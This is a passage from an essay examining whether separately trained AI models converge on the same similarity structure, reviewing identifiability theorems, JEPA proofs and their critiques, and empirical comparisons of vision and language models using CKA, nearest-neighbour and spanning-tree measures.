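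The same difficulty is well known in nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown mixture of them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version for continuous factors in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Given two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new factor depends on all the old ones and the new factors have exactly the same distribution. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the original and scrambled versions "look the same" even to a learner with unlimited data. Finding independent factors also isn't evidence that the true ones are independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that a standard construction produces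 independent components from dependent sources.

Some of these scramblings are harmless for similarity. If two independent factors follow the same bell curve, the data form a round cloud when plotted. Rotating the whole cloud about its centre mixes the factors but preserves every distance. Suppose instead that we rotate each point about the centre by one full turn for every unit of its distance from the centre. The cloud as a whole looks the same, but distances between points can change. The points (1, 0) and (1.5, 0), which were half a unit apart, are now at (1, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which are 2.5 units apart. Two learners could therefore account for the data equally well and disagree about which things are alike.

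Like Watanabe's theorem, this result depends on a symmetry, but here the only relabellings allowed are those that leave the frequencies unchanged. Locatello and colleagues concluded that a learner needs a bias and data that suit that bias. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The team also found no reliable way to identify good models without labels for the true factors.

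### What restores uniqueness

Knowing the day each photograph was taken could let us tell the three columns apart. Suppose the first camera takes 80 percent of the pictures on Monday and 20 percent on Tuesday, while half the fruit is round on both days. On Wednesday 80 percent of the fruit is round and on Thursday 20 percent, while each camera takes half the pictures. If each day has the same number of pictures, the four kinds of photograph are still equally common overall, and the three columns look as interchangeable as before. But on Monday the third feature is true of 80 percent of the round fruit and only 20 percent of the long fruit, so it isn't independent of shape. On Wednesday it is true of 80 percent of the first camera's pictures and only 20 percent of the second's, so it isn't independent of camera. Shape and camera are the only pair that is independent on all four days.

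*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the general result. If an additional variable, such as time or an experimental condition, changes the distributions of the factors in enough different ways, the factors become identifiable, except for their order and a separate transformation of each. Here the real factors are privileged because we know which pictures belong to the same day and assume that the factors are independent within a day. People have this kind of information because they live through time, but a network trained on shuffled, undated photographs doesn't. Even where both have it, the theorem would guarantee only that they find the same features. Each could still stretch one feature relative to another, as the camera machine stretches grain.

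Uniqueness can also follow from a learner's predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers models that compare the representation of an input with a vector for each possible output, as language models do when they predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every output, and their vectors are varied enough, their representations match up to an invertible linear transformation. Each model's representations can then be predicted perfectly from the other's by a linear map, but the transformation can still stretch some features relative to others.

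Near agreement in predictions guarantees much less than exact agreement does. Nielsen and colleagues constructed a second model by rearranging the first one's clusters of inputs together with the matching output vectors. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers. Only the small probabilities they give to the other answers reveal the different arrangements, and these shrink towards zero. The models' predictions become nearly identical, although no linear transformation relates their representations. The researchers also found substantial differences between the representations of well-performing classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In simulations, wider networks had more similar representations.

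In these results, the outputs a model must predict determine which similarity structure is privileged. People do not assign a probability to every possible next token, so we could infer little about agreement with people from exact agreement between two language models. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the objective and the training procedure determine which kinds of agreement separately trained models reliably reach.

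### Similarity as occurring together

Huh and colleagues proposed a more specific answer, that similarity comes from how often events occur together. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the probability that two events occur near each other with what it would be if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

For example, suppose a camera at a pond records tadpoles a quarter of the time, frogs a quarter of the time and pebbles half the time. We repeatedly pick two moments from the same season and note what the camera recorded at each. The table uses base-2 logarithms.

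| First and second event | Probability in the same season | Probability if unrelated | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadpole, tadpole | 4/32 | 2/32 | 1.00 |
| Frog, frog | 4/32 | 2/32 | 1.00 |
| Pebble, pebble | 14/32 | 8/32 | 0.81 |
| Tadpole, frog | 3/32 | 2/32 | 0.58 |
| Tadpole, pebble | 1/32 | 4/32 | −2.00 |
| Frog, pebble | 1/32 | 4/32 | −2.00 |

A contrastive learner is trained to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The best way to do this is to judge each pair by the ratio of its probabilities in the two cases. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a learner that scores pairs by the inner product of their representations learns inner products equal to the PMI plus a constant. The constant cancels when we compute distances, so the table determines the whole similarity structure. Tadpoles end up at a distance of 0.9 from frogs and 2.4 from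 pebbles.

Suppose a second learner reads a diary that records the same events in words. If each event has its own word, the diary has the same probabilities as the pictures, so the second learner arrives at the same distances from words alone. This requires every medium to preserve all the information about which event occurred. If the diary uses one word for both frogs and pebbles, tadpoles occur near that word only two thirds as often as chance would predict, and the learner can no longer detect their association with frogs. Huh and colleagues suggest that when a sense or a language loses information, this limits how closely learners can agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions made the representations of language models more similar to those of image models.

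They also tested the idea on colours, by counting which colours occur together in photographs and modelling which colour words occur together in text. Both methods gave roughly the layout of colours that people perceive. This is good evidence that a learner can find the same structure from either images or text, but weaker evidence that a mind unlike ours would find it, because cameras record colour in three channels chosen to suit human eyes, and people wrote the text.

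The argument assumes a particular way of dividing the world into events and a particular window within which events count as occurring together. Tadpoles might be grouped with pebbles, which lie in the same water, if the window is one second, but they would be grouped with frogs if it is a year. People and machines that watch the same ponds may use similar windows. But a language model's window is a stretch of text, and people do not write about things in proportion to how often they see them.

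Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise four objections in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, one of which is this mismatch between datasets. Another is that practical representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, and nobody has shown that a PMI table covering billions of items fits into so few. Contrastive learners such as CLIP also adjust a temperature setting that the derivation holds fixed, which changes the best solution. Finally, it is unclear how the result applies to models that are not contrastive, including most language models.

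### Two observations of one scene

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a theorem for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). In the version they study, a JEPA learns to give the two members of each training pair similar representations. A second part of its objective stops it from giving everything the same representation. In the simplest case, the learner chooses a function h of the state of the world that minimizes the average of

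‖h(z) − h(z′)‖²

over training pairs (z, z′), while each coordinate of h has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.

The theorem concerns learners with different media, such as images and text. It assumes that each medium loses no information, that the pairs relate the same states of the world equally often in every medium, and that the best solution is unique up to rotation. Since a lossless medium changes only the symbols that represent the world, all the learners face the same minimization problem, and their solutions can differ only by a rotation. This is stronger than agreement up to a linear transformation, because a rotation preserves every distance.

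In the pond example, the pairs determine which numbers a JEPA learns. If it can store only one number per event and is trained on the pairs in the table, it gives tadpoles and frogs 1 and pebbles −1, or the same with the signs reversed, with an average loss of 0.5. The values 1.41 for tadpoles, −1.41 for frogs and 0 for pebbles also have mean 0 and variance 1, but their loss would be 1.75 because tadpoles and frogs so often form a pair. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the solution is unique up to rotation whenever there is a gap like this between the directions the learner keeps and the next best one.

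*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) pointed out within weeks that the gap disappears if both members of every pair always show the same state. If tadpoles pair only with tadpoles, frogs with frogs and pebbles with pebbles, both solutions above have a loss of zero, although one puts tadpoles with frogs and the other puts them as far apart as possible. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, the set of equally good solutions has 436 dimensions, and rotations account for only 28 of them. This is very close to the ugly duckling theorem, since a learner told only that each thing is the same as itself has no reason to find any two different things more alike than any other two.

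Li does not dispute the proof. Balestriero and LeCun's formal statement allows pairs that join different but related states, and with such pairs it holds if the gap exists. But they introduce their pairs as two observations of one scene, and read strictly, such pairs do not connect different scenes. Pairs of real captions do so indirectly because captions lose information. "A dog on a beach", for example, fits many photographs. Li's analysis confirms that such overlaps can make one learner's solution unique up to rotation. They do not guarantee that a second medium will yield the same solution, because captions blur together different scenes than photographs do.

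The method used in the experiments pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution. Balestriero and LeCun assumed uniqueness for this method without proving it, and *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) constructs cases in which uniqueness fails. If there are only two scenes, a learner that encodes only the scene produces just two values, which fit a bell curve poorly. It can improve the fit by also encoding irrelevant variation, such as lighting. In one of Xu's examples, every best solution separates two observations of the same scene, and swapping them gives another best solution that no rotation can produce. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that a target distribution that does not suit the real factors can also force the learner to distort them.

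### How well the predictions held up

Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's assumptions exactly. The experiments are better seen as testing the looser prediction that networks agree more when their training pairs are separate observations of a scene.

The first test used 29,000 photographs with five human captions each. One text network learned from different captions of the same photograph, a second from altered fragments of a single caption, and a third by next-token prediction. None of them saw an image. Their mutual 10-nearest-neighbour scores with a separately trained image network were 0.062, 0.047 and 0.042, against a chance level of 0.010. The order was as predicted, but even a score of 0.062 means the networks shared, on average, fewer than one of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With DINOv2, a much stronger image network, the scores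 were 0.232, 0.132 and 0.122.

Balestriero and LeCun explain why next-token prediction does poorly by treating it as a JEPA that pairs a passage with its continuation. The passage and continuation share an author's wording and style as well as a subject, so the network uses some of its capacity to represent style, which has no counterpart in a photograph.

On a larger collection of web texts, a network trained on several descriptions of each image scored 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples. A next-token network of the same size scored 0.111 after 900 million samples, 42 times as many. Li objects that this comparison rests on a single checkpoint and mixes different definitions of a sample. Each sample for the first network contained three texts, so the next-token network used only 14 times as many tokens, and it may have reached 0.109 well before its only scored checkpoint.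 But two smaller networks, trained in the same two ways on 21.6 million samples each, scored 0.108 and 0.071 respectively, so the advantage does not depend on that checkpoint. After 900 million samples, the network trained on descriptions reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times its size.

A larger concern is that an AI captioner that could see the images wrote two of the three texts for each web image. When the researchers replaced these with paraphrases written without the image, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Much of the agreement at this scale therefore depended on a system that had already learned to connect pictures with words.

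There is some direct evidence for a rotation. To caption photographs, the researchers fitted a map from image representations to text representations on one dataset and tested it on another. An unrestricted linear map did slightly better than a rotation on the first dataset (0.531 against 0.504 on a standard measure of agreement with human captions) but clearly worse on the second (0.635 against 0.802). However, *DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026), which used chest X-rays with their reports and two kinds of satellite image, found a strong rotational relation between networks trained jointly but a much weaker one between networks trained separately. This does not contradict the theorem, because their training pairs were altered versions of a single observation.

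The decision about which observations show the same scene therefore determines which similarity structure is privileged. In these experiments, people made that decision by grouping captions under photographs. The mathematics would work equally well if someone paired photographs by camera, and the networks would then agree about sensor grain. A video experiment also suggests that the choice of pairs matters. DINOv2, which learned from pairs of crops of one photograph, agreed more with a network trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames of a clip (0.132). People get several observations of one scene when, for instance, they walk around a tree or look at a lemon while holding it. A robot could get the same pairs without human labels. The theorem does not address whether human brains minimize anything like a JEPA's objective.

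Next-token predictors can also come to agree if their texts share a hidden structure. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated artificial languages with the same upper-level grammar but different surface rules. Their theory predicts that a model trained on several such languages will give a sentence and its translation similar neighbours, mostly in its middle layers. Transformers trained on the same data behaved much as predicted. The languages came to share coordinates as well as neighbours only when enough sentences mixed them. Here the shared upper-level grammar singles out one similarity structure, and the researchers built that grammar in. Human languages presumably share an upper level because people everywhere talk about similar things, but we can infer little from that about a learner that never reads human text.

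### Agreement on a short list of attributes

Bangachev and colleagues locate the agreement between models in the attributes that their representations encode. In their model, the representation of an object x is

f(x) = A (z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + η(x).

The list z(x), which is the same for all models, has a 1 for each attribute that x has and a 0 for every other attribute. Each model has its own weights m(x) for those attributes, its own direction for each attribute (the columns of A) and its own error η(x). The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of the list by its weight. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the errors are small, the inner product of a model's representations of two objects is roughly what you get by multiplying the objects' weights for each attribute they share and adding up the products.

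This is almost Watanabe's count of shared properties, but it uses a short list of attributes, and each object has only a few of them. Models with the same list tend to have the same close neighbours, because objects that share many attributes are close in all of them. Their larger-scale geometry can differ because they weight the attributes differently. If a lemon shares "citrus" with an orange and "yellow" with a banana, which fruit it is closer to depends on which attribute the model weights more. The guarantee about neighbours therefore assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits.

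To test the idea, the researchers took 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. They used sparse autoencoders to re-express each representation as a sum of 32 to 128 features from a dictionary of 16,384. The sparse versions usually agreed more than the originals, especially between text and images. Subtracting each model's average representation also increased agreement. Language models agreed more about common words than rare ones, and the shortfall in agreement shrank roughly as one over the square root of word frequency, as sampling error would.

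These results suggest that some of the disagreement between models comes from noise and design quirks, which more data or a simple correction can reduce. They do not explain where the list of attributes comes from. That list depends partly on a preference for few attributes per object and on the researchers' decision to drop features that were active on more than 10 percent of the items or on almost none. Sparse autoencoders are also known not to find a unique set of features. People may well describe objects by a few attributes too, but the study compared only models. Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, and most of their training data came from people.

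### Simple for whom?

Huh and colleagues also appeal to simplicity. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that can do them all, but a scrambled representation can still work if later layers undo the scrambling. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. If so, different networks should avoid needless scrambling and settle on the same few solutions. By Schaffer's conservation law, a preference for simplicity helps only if simple rules are more common in the world than complex ones, which seems to be true.

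The classic definition of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, favours hypotheses with short programs. But the length depends on the programming language, as it did for Imafuku's weights. The usual reply is that for any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

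|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K is the length of the shortest program in each language. The constant is at most the length of a program that translates between them, so with enough data it stops mattering. With limited data it can decide everything. If "green" is ten bits shorter than "grue" in one language and ten bits longer in the other, a constant of a thousand bits does nothing to settle which is simpler. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) accordingly notes that one could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that every predictor is biased towards simplicity by some measure of length. To learn that a network prefers simple functions is therefore to learn little until someone specifies the measure.

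A neural network's architecture and training method specify its reference language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that keeping a network's weights small, as training often does, is already a strong preference for short programs. Most large networks have similar parts and learn by similar methods, so they nearly share a reference language, which is a good reason to expect them to agree with one another. Brains have different parts and learn differently. Some rules, such as "grue", are probably complicated for both. But a network can detect sensor grain by comparing neighbouring pixels and needs many more steps to recognize a lemon, while a person recognizes a lemon at a glance and needs instruments to find the grain.

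## Comparing AI models with one another

The theorems assume conditions that no real network meets exactly, so they don't show how much networks agree in practice. Researchers can measure this by giving trained networks the same items and comparing the results. Huh and colleagues did this in 2024, in the experiment behind their Platonic representation hypothesis, and many later studies re-analyse or extend it.

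### The 2024 experiment

Their first comparison used 78 vision models and 1,000 photographs of places. They scored the similarity of each pair of models by mutual 10-nearest neighbours. They also counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could solve, meaning it reached at least 80 percent of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks agreed closely with one another, while weak models varied more. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks that each learned from a different collection of images, some computer-generated. A model's capability may therefore partly reflect how much its training images looked like ordinary photographs.

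In a harder test, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, which have no medium in common. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then tested whether images with similar representations had captions with similar representations. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Some vision models had learned to classify labelled photographs and others to fill in hidden patches. The vision models also included DINOv2, which had learned from images alone, and CLIP, which had learned from images paired with text. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the best score.

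Language models that predicted web text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also shared more neighbours with the language models. CLIP shared the most, as expected of a model trained on captions, but it shared fewer after further training on image labels alone. Language models that shared more neighbours with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

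But the highest score was only 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would share about a tenth of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement. They also reported that their first attempts with CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities, showed only a very weak trend. They justified switching to nearest neighbours by arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable if the aim is to find shared categories, but a similarity structure also includes distant pairs.

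### Why larger networks look more alike

More capable models usually have more layers and more features in each layer. Gröger and colleagues (ICML 2026) showed that both raise similarity scores, even between networks that have nothing in common.

To see why width matters, suppose that two networks respond to n items with pure noise, so that their features are independent and each has a variance of 1. Any feature of the first network will still correlate slightly with any feature of the second by accident, and the square of this accidental covariance averages 1/(n − 1). If the networks have d₁ and d₂ features, the squares add up to

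d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

on average. CKA's numerator is proportional to this sum, so it grows with width. For two networks with d features each, the whole score comes to roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, networks of 1,024 random features would score about 0.5, and networks of 4,096 would score about 0.8. The features of real networks overlap with one another, which makes the effect smaller, but it does not go away.

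In a very wide random representation, every item is almost equally unlike every other, a result closely related to the ugly duckling theorem. Two networks with such representations have matching tables of similarities, so CKA scores them as similar. Mutual k-nearest neighbours largely avoids this problem because its chance level does not depend on width.

Deeper networks can get higher similarity scores by chance because researchers search for the best-matching pair of layers. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs to compare, and the best of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected best score is at most the average plus a term that grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In their simulations, the best CKA score between unrelated networks rose steadily as they added layers.

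Their correction repeats the entire analysis on shuffled data. They reassign the captions to images at random, use the same reassignment for every layer, and again record the best score over all pairs of layers. After many shuffles they find the score τ that chance exceeds only about 5 percent of the time. An observed score s then becomes

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

If τ is 0.30, for example, an observed score of 0.44 becomes 0.20, any score below 0.30 becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Correcting each pair of layers separately would not be enough, because choosing the best pair afterwards would inflate the result again.

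They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the 2024 design with 1,024 image–caption pairs of the same kind. The table gives the correlation between each measure of agreement and the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | whole patterns, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
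| Mutual k-NN | which items are neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The 0.85 in the last row measures how reliably better language models share more neighbours with vision models, not how many they share, which is still a small number. The global measures lost much of their link with capability, and corrected CKA did not rise systematically with model size. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between neighbour and global measures when they compared language models with video models, but there neighbour agreement rose clearly only for the larger video models.

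They also tested whether models agree about the distances to nearby items, using a version of CKA that is sensitive only to small distances. After correction, they found no agreement. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near one another. They reported little evidence of convergence in global structure, but did not rule it out.

### Shared links and their lengths

Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore distances, whereas CKA is global and takes distances into account. In September 2026, You and colleagues introduced a global measure that ignores distances, to separate the effects of these two differences.

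They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree on n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two trees have in common. In the fruit example, the person's tree links orange to lemon, lemon to banana, and banana to cucumber. The stretched machine's tree has the same three links, although one is much longer, so its score is 1. The swapped machine's tree has two of the three and the camera machine's has one, so their scores are 2/3 and 1/3.

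You et al. applied this measure to the same 204 pairings of models and corrected the scores by the same kind of shuffling. In all 204 pairs, the models agreed on both neighbours and trees more than chance would explain. Tree agreement, like neighbour agreement, generally rose with capability, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.968 across pairs.

They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

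exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models and t is the tolerance. With t = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other counts for half. With t = 0.1, it counts for almost nothing.

| Tolerance t | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| lengths ignored | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

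Scores necessarily fell as the test became stricter. More importantly, they also stopped rising with capability, for both neighbours and trees. The two measures differed clearly only under the strictest tests. With t = 0.001, all the model pairs still agreed more than expected by chance on neighbours, but only 85.3 percent did on trees. With t = 0.0001, the figures were 89.7 percent for neighbours and 40.2 percent for trees.

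The figures in the table are about what we would expect if the lengths of a shared link typically differed by 15 percent or slightly more. In representations with thousands of features, most distances are of similar size, so a 15 percent difference can easily change which of two items is closer.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. Much of the correlation between the two scores therefore follows from how they are defined. The remaining links connect one cluster to another, so agreement on them would be new information, for instance that fruit links to vegetables rather than to vehicles. But the tree uses only 1,023 of the 523,776 possible pairs of items, and mostly the closest ones. Neither measure tests whether an orange is more like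 a hammer than like a cloud. CKA does include such pairs, and most of the apparent convergence it measured came from the models' width and depth.

So better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors and, to some extent, on which clusters are adjacent, but there is no comparable evidence that they increasingly agree on distances. We would expect this if models share a list of attributes but weight them differently, as Bangachev and colleagues proposed.

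### Matching pictures to words without pairs

All these scores require knowing in advance which caption belongs to which image. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) asked whether the similarity structures alone are enough to work out the pairing, in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*.

One study compared a vision model with a language model on ten everyday classes, such as cats, dogs and airplanes. For each class, it averaged the vision model's representations of many images and, separately, the language model's representations of several short texts. This gave two tables of distances between classes, one from images and one from text. The study then tried all 3,628,800 ways of pairing the ten image averages with the ten text averages and picked the one that made the two tables most alike.

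This could not work if Watanabe's symmetry held, because every two classes would be equally far apart and all 3,628,800 pairings would fit equally well. A random pairing gets 10 percent of the classes right on average, and most of the models did better. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, did best, getting 80 percent of the classes right on one set of images and 100 percent on another. A vision model's training method affected the results more than its size did.

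For one pair of models, matching by the full table of distances also worked better than matching by nearest neighbours (69.5 against 59 percent on the first set, and 79 against 70 percent on the second). This seems to contradict the finding that models agree on neighbours but not on distances. The likely reason for the difference is that this task is much easier. Averaging over many images removes the peculiarities of each one, and ten classes that include both animals and vehicles differ in obvious ways, so rough agreement about distances is enough. The experiment did not test whether the agreement grows with capability.

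The method did less well with finer distinctions. Schnaus and colleagues could match some larger sets of classes, but they had used the correct pairing to select sets whose distances already agreed, so those results are best cases. Adding certain other classes made the matching worse. In a more realistic trial, they had an algorithm sort unlabelled images into ten clusters, then named the clusters by matching them to words. This gave 51 percent of the images the right name with the best pair of models.

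### What 162 vision models have in common

A similarity score does not show which features two models share. To find out, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 pictures, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each a list of how strongly every picture belongs to some grouping, such as food or red things. They matched each dimension with its closest counterpart in every other model and scored how well it recurred, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match in all of them.

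The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, while repeated runs on a single model agreed at about 0.84. The researchers also showed people the 64 pictures that ranked highest on a dimension and asked what the pictures had in common. People saw no pattern 78 percent of the time for the least shared dimensions, but only 4 percent of the time for the most shared. For the most shared dimensions, 80 percent of the time they saw a common kind of object or idea, sometimes along with a similar appearance.

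This is good evidence that vision models share recognizable categories and not just sensitivity to edges and colours. But the pictures came from object categories that people have names for, which makes dimensions that follow human categories easier to find. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis on pictures of objects in cluttered rooms and at odd angles, the ranking of the models stayed much the same, but those were still household objects.

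The unshared dimensions mattered just as much to each model's similarity structure, since removing a widely shared dimension generally damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities no more than removing one that few other models had. This helps explain the earlier results, of which the camera machine was an extreme case. Two models can both have a dimension for fruit and still produce different distances, because roughly as much of each distance comes from features the other model lacks as from features they share.

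The study also complicates the claim that agreement rises with capability. A model's average score did not reliably correlate with its image-classification accuracy (−0.04 across 101 models) or its size (0.08 across all 162). The 2024 comparison of vision models included some very weak ones and considered only close neighbours, whereas the score here averages over all 50 dimensions, including the idiosyncratic ones. So capability predicts agreement between vision and language models on neighbours, but it does not predict agreement on every measure or in every collection of models.

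### Can one model use another's representations?

Two models might have similar representations without being able to use each other's. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use each other's representations to recall facts. When a model reads "The capital of Germany is", its earlier layers build a representation at the word "Germany", and its later layers use that representation to look up "Berlin". The researchers took another model's representation of "France", converted it, and put it in place of the first model's representation of "Germany". The transfer had worked if the first model then answered "Paris".

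The conversion was very simple. It turned the donor's representation z into

m₂ + sR(z − m₁),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average representations in the donor and the recipient, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. The researchers calculated R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew, then tested them on subjects they had not used.

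Across 20 pairings of 12 models, the recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41 percent of cases. When the researchers used the recipient's own representation of "France", which needs no conversion, the figure was 55 percent. Random rotations and other controls never exceeded 2.2 percent. Going through a third model, which takes two rotations in a row, kept a median of 99 percent of the direct rotation's accuracy.

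The recipient retrieves "Paris" from its own weights and takes only the way of identifying France from the donor model. Sometimes the donor's representation worked better than the recipient's own, enabling recipients to recall 18 percent of the facts they had stored but had failed to recall.

This is stronger evidence of a shared similarity structure than a good linear prediction would be. A linear map can stretch some features and shrink others, which is how the camera machine got a perfect score. A rotation with one overall scale keeps distances in proportion, so if a single rotation works for thousands of subjects, the two models must arrange those subjects in roughly the same pattern. More flexible conversions rarely did better. Ridge regression beat the rotation in 1 pairing and lost in 11. That comparison is weak evidence, though, because flexible methods need more examples, and a version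 of ridge regression with the scale restored won 4 pairings and lost 3.

The result is compatible with the weak agreement about distances in the 204 pairs. Each of those pairs compared a vision model with a language model, whereas all 12 models here learned from text. The items here were the subjects of 16 types of fact, such as capitals and authors. Language models may well agree with one another about the distances between countries but agree much less with vision models about pictures and captions.

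*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) seems at first to directly challenge the idea that AI models share a similarity structure. The researchers gave language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal state whether its answer would be right, then applied the classifier to other models. It was correct 66 percent of the time, so the models seemed to share some information about correctness. But when the researchers erased that information from a model's internal state, only 1.5 percent of its answers changed on the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved, and 5.5 percent on 224 problems that at least ten of them had solved.

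The shared information was limited. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time. There is also no obvious reason it should affect the answers, just as a student may sense that a question is hard without that determining what they write. The experiment shows that information can be present in many models without any of them relying on it, but not that this is true of shared representations in general. In the capital-city experiment, for example, changing one representation changed the answer.

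Another result from Usama and Chang matters more for the convergence debate. Models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. Each group had only about 200 problems and each layer had far more features, so CKA would be high even for unrelated models. This probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because they were similar in size and neighbour agreement differed in the same direction. Similar representations can therefore reflect shared failure as well as a shared grasp of the facts.

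Second, untrained networks with random weights agreed with one another more than trained ones did, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, and shared more neighbours. Random networks can agree because they roughly preserve the similarities in their input, as Schnaus and colleagues found for images. Shuffling does not correct for this, because the inherited similarities are real properties of the items. Comparisons within one medium therefore need untrained networks as a second baseline. Mahner and colleagues included this baseline, and their untrained networks scored close to zero.

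### The models learned from the same people

Agreement between these models may add little evidence of an objective structure, because most of them learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, often from the same websites. Even DINOv2, which used no captions, learned from pictures that people had usually taken of things with names. The models might therefore agree because of human habits of attention and not because of how the world is. Huh and colleagues themselves raised a related worry, that researchers often aim to build systems that resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Usama and Chang cite work by Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025) as showing that overlap between datasets and between tasks makes models more similar.

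The best available evidence on this comes from controlled comparisons by Mahner and colleagues. Scores varied less among seven CLIP models with the same design but trained on different web collections than among seven models picked at random. Models trained on the standard ImageNet collection scored about the same as matched models trained on a much larger version. The exact choice of web pictures therefore seems to matter little, but the range of subjects may matter more. Among four models that differed only in their training pictures, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on many kinds of object scored 0.102 to 0.106.

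Shared data is not enough to produce agreement either. The study included 25 networks with the same design and training pictures, each trained on a different task. Groups of these networks averaged only 0.05 to 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes scored highest, and one trained to remove visual noise scored lowest. This counts against the simplest version of the objection but gives some support to a broader one, because people also chose the tasks.

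None of these comparisons removes human selection from the data. For a better test, researchers could train one group of networks on web photographs and another on footage that nobody had framed, such as video from cameras on wandering robots or animals, then compare the groups on pictures that neither had seen. They could also mix the two sources in different proportions to measure how much agreement comes from overlap in training data. If networks with no overlap still placed the same pictures close together, the cause would have to be the world or the networks' design, and repeating the test with very different designs would help separate the two.

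Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a test in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated settings, including a maze and a length of rope. Each network received the simulation through a different fixed, ready-made vision model. In most settings, the networks that used SigLIP and MAE, two quite different vision models, came to share more neighbours with one that used DINOv2 as training went on. Similarity between the vision models does not fully explain this, because agreement usually fell below its starting level early in training and often rose again later.

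No person had photographed or captioned the simulated scenes, so learning to predict the same events can by itself bring networks closer together. But in each setting all the networks learned from the same events, and their vision models had already learned from human pictures. The experiment therefore varied the starting point and kept the data fixed, while answering the objection would require varying the data and keeping the starting point fixed. One network, which used an older kind of vision model called a ResNet, stayed far from the others. It was also the worst at planning in four of the five settings, so its different design or its poor performance could explain the distance. Another way around the objection is to compare models with brains, which did not learn from the web.

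The objection that AI systems got their similarity structure from us does not count against the claim that present systems share it. It is a serious objection to inferring that the world determines that structure, or that a future system that learns mainly from its own experience would arrive at it too.

### What the representations are about

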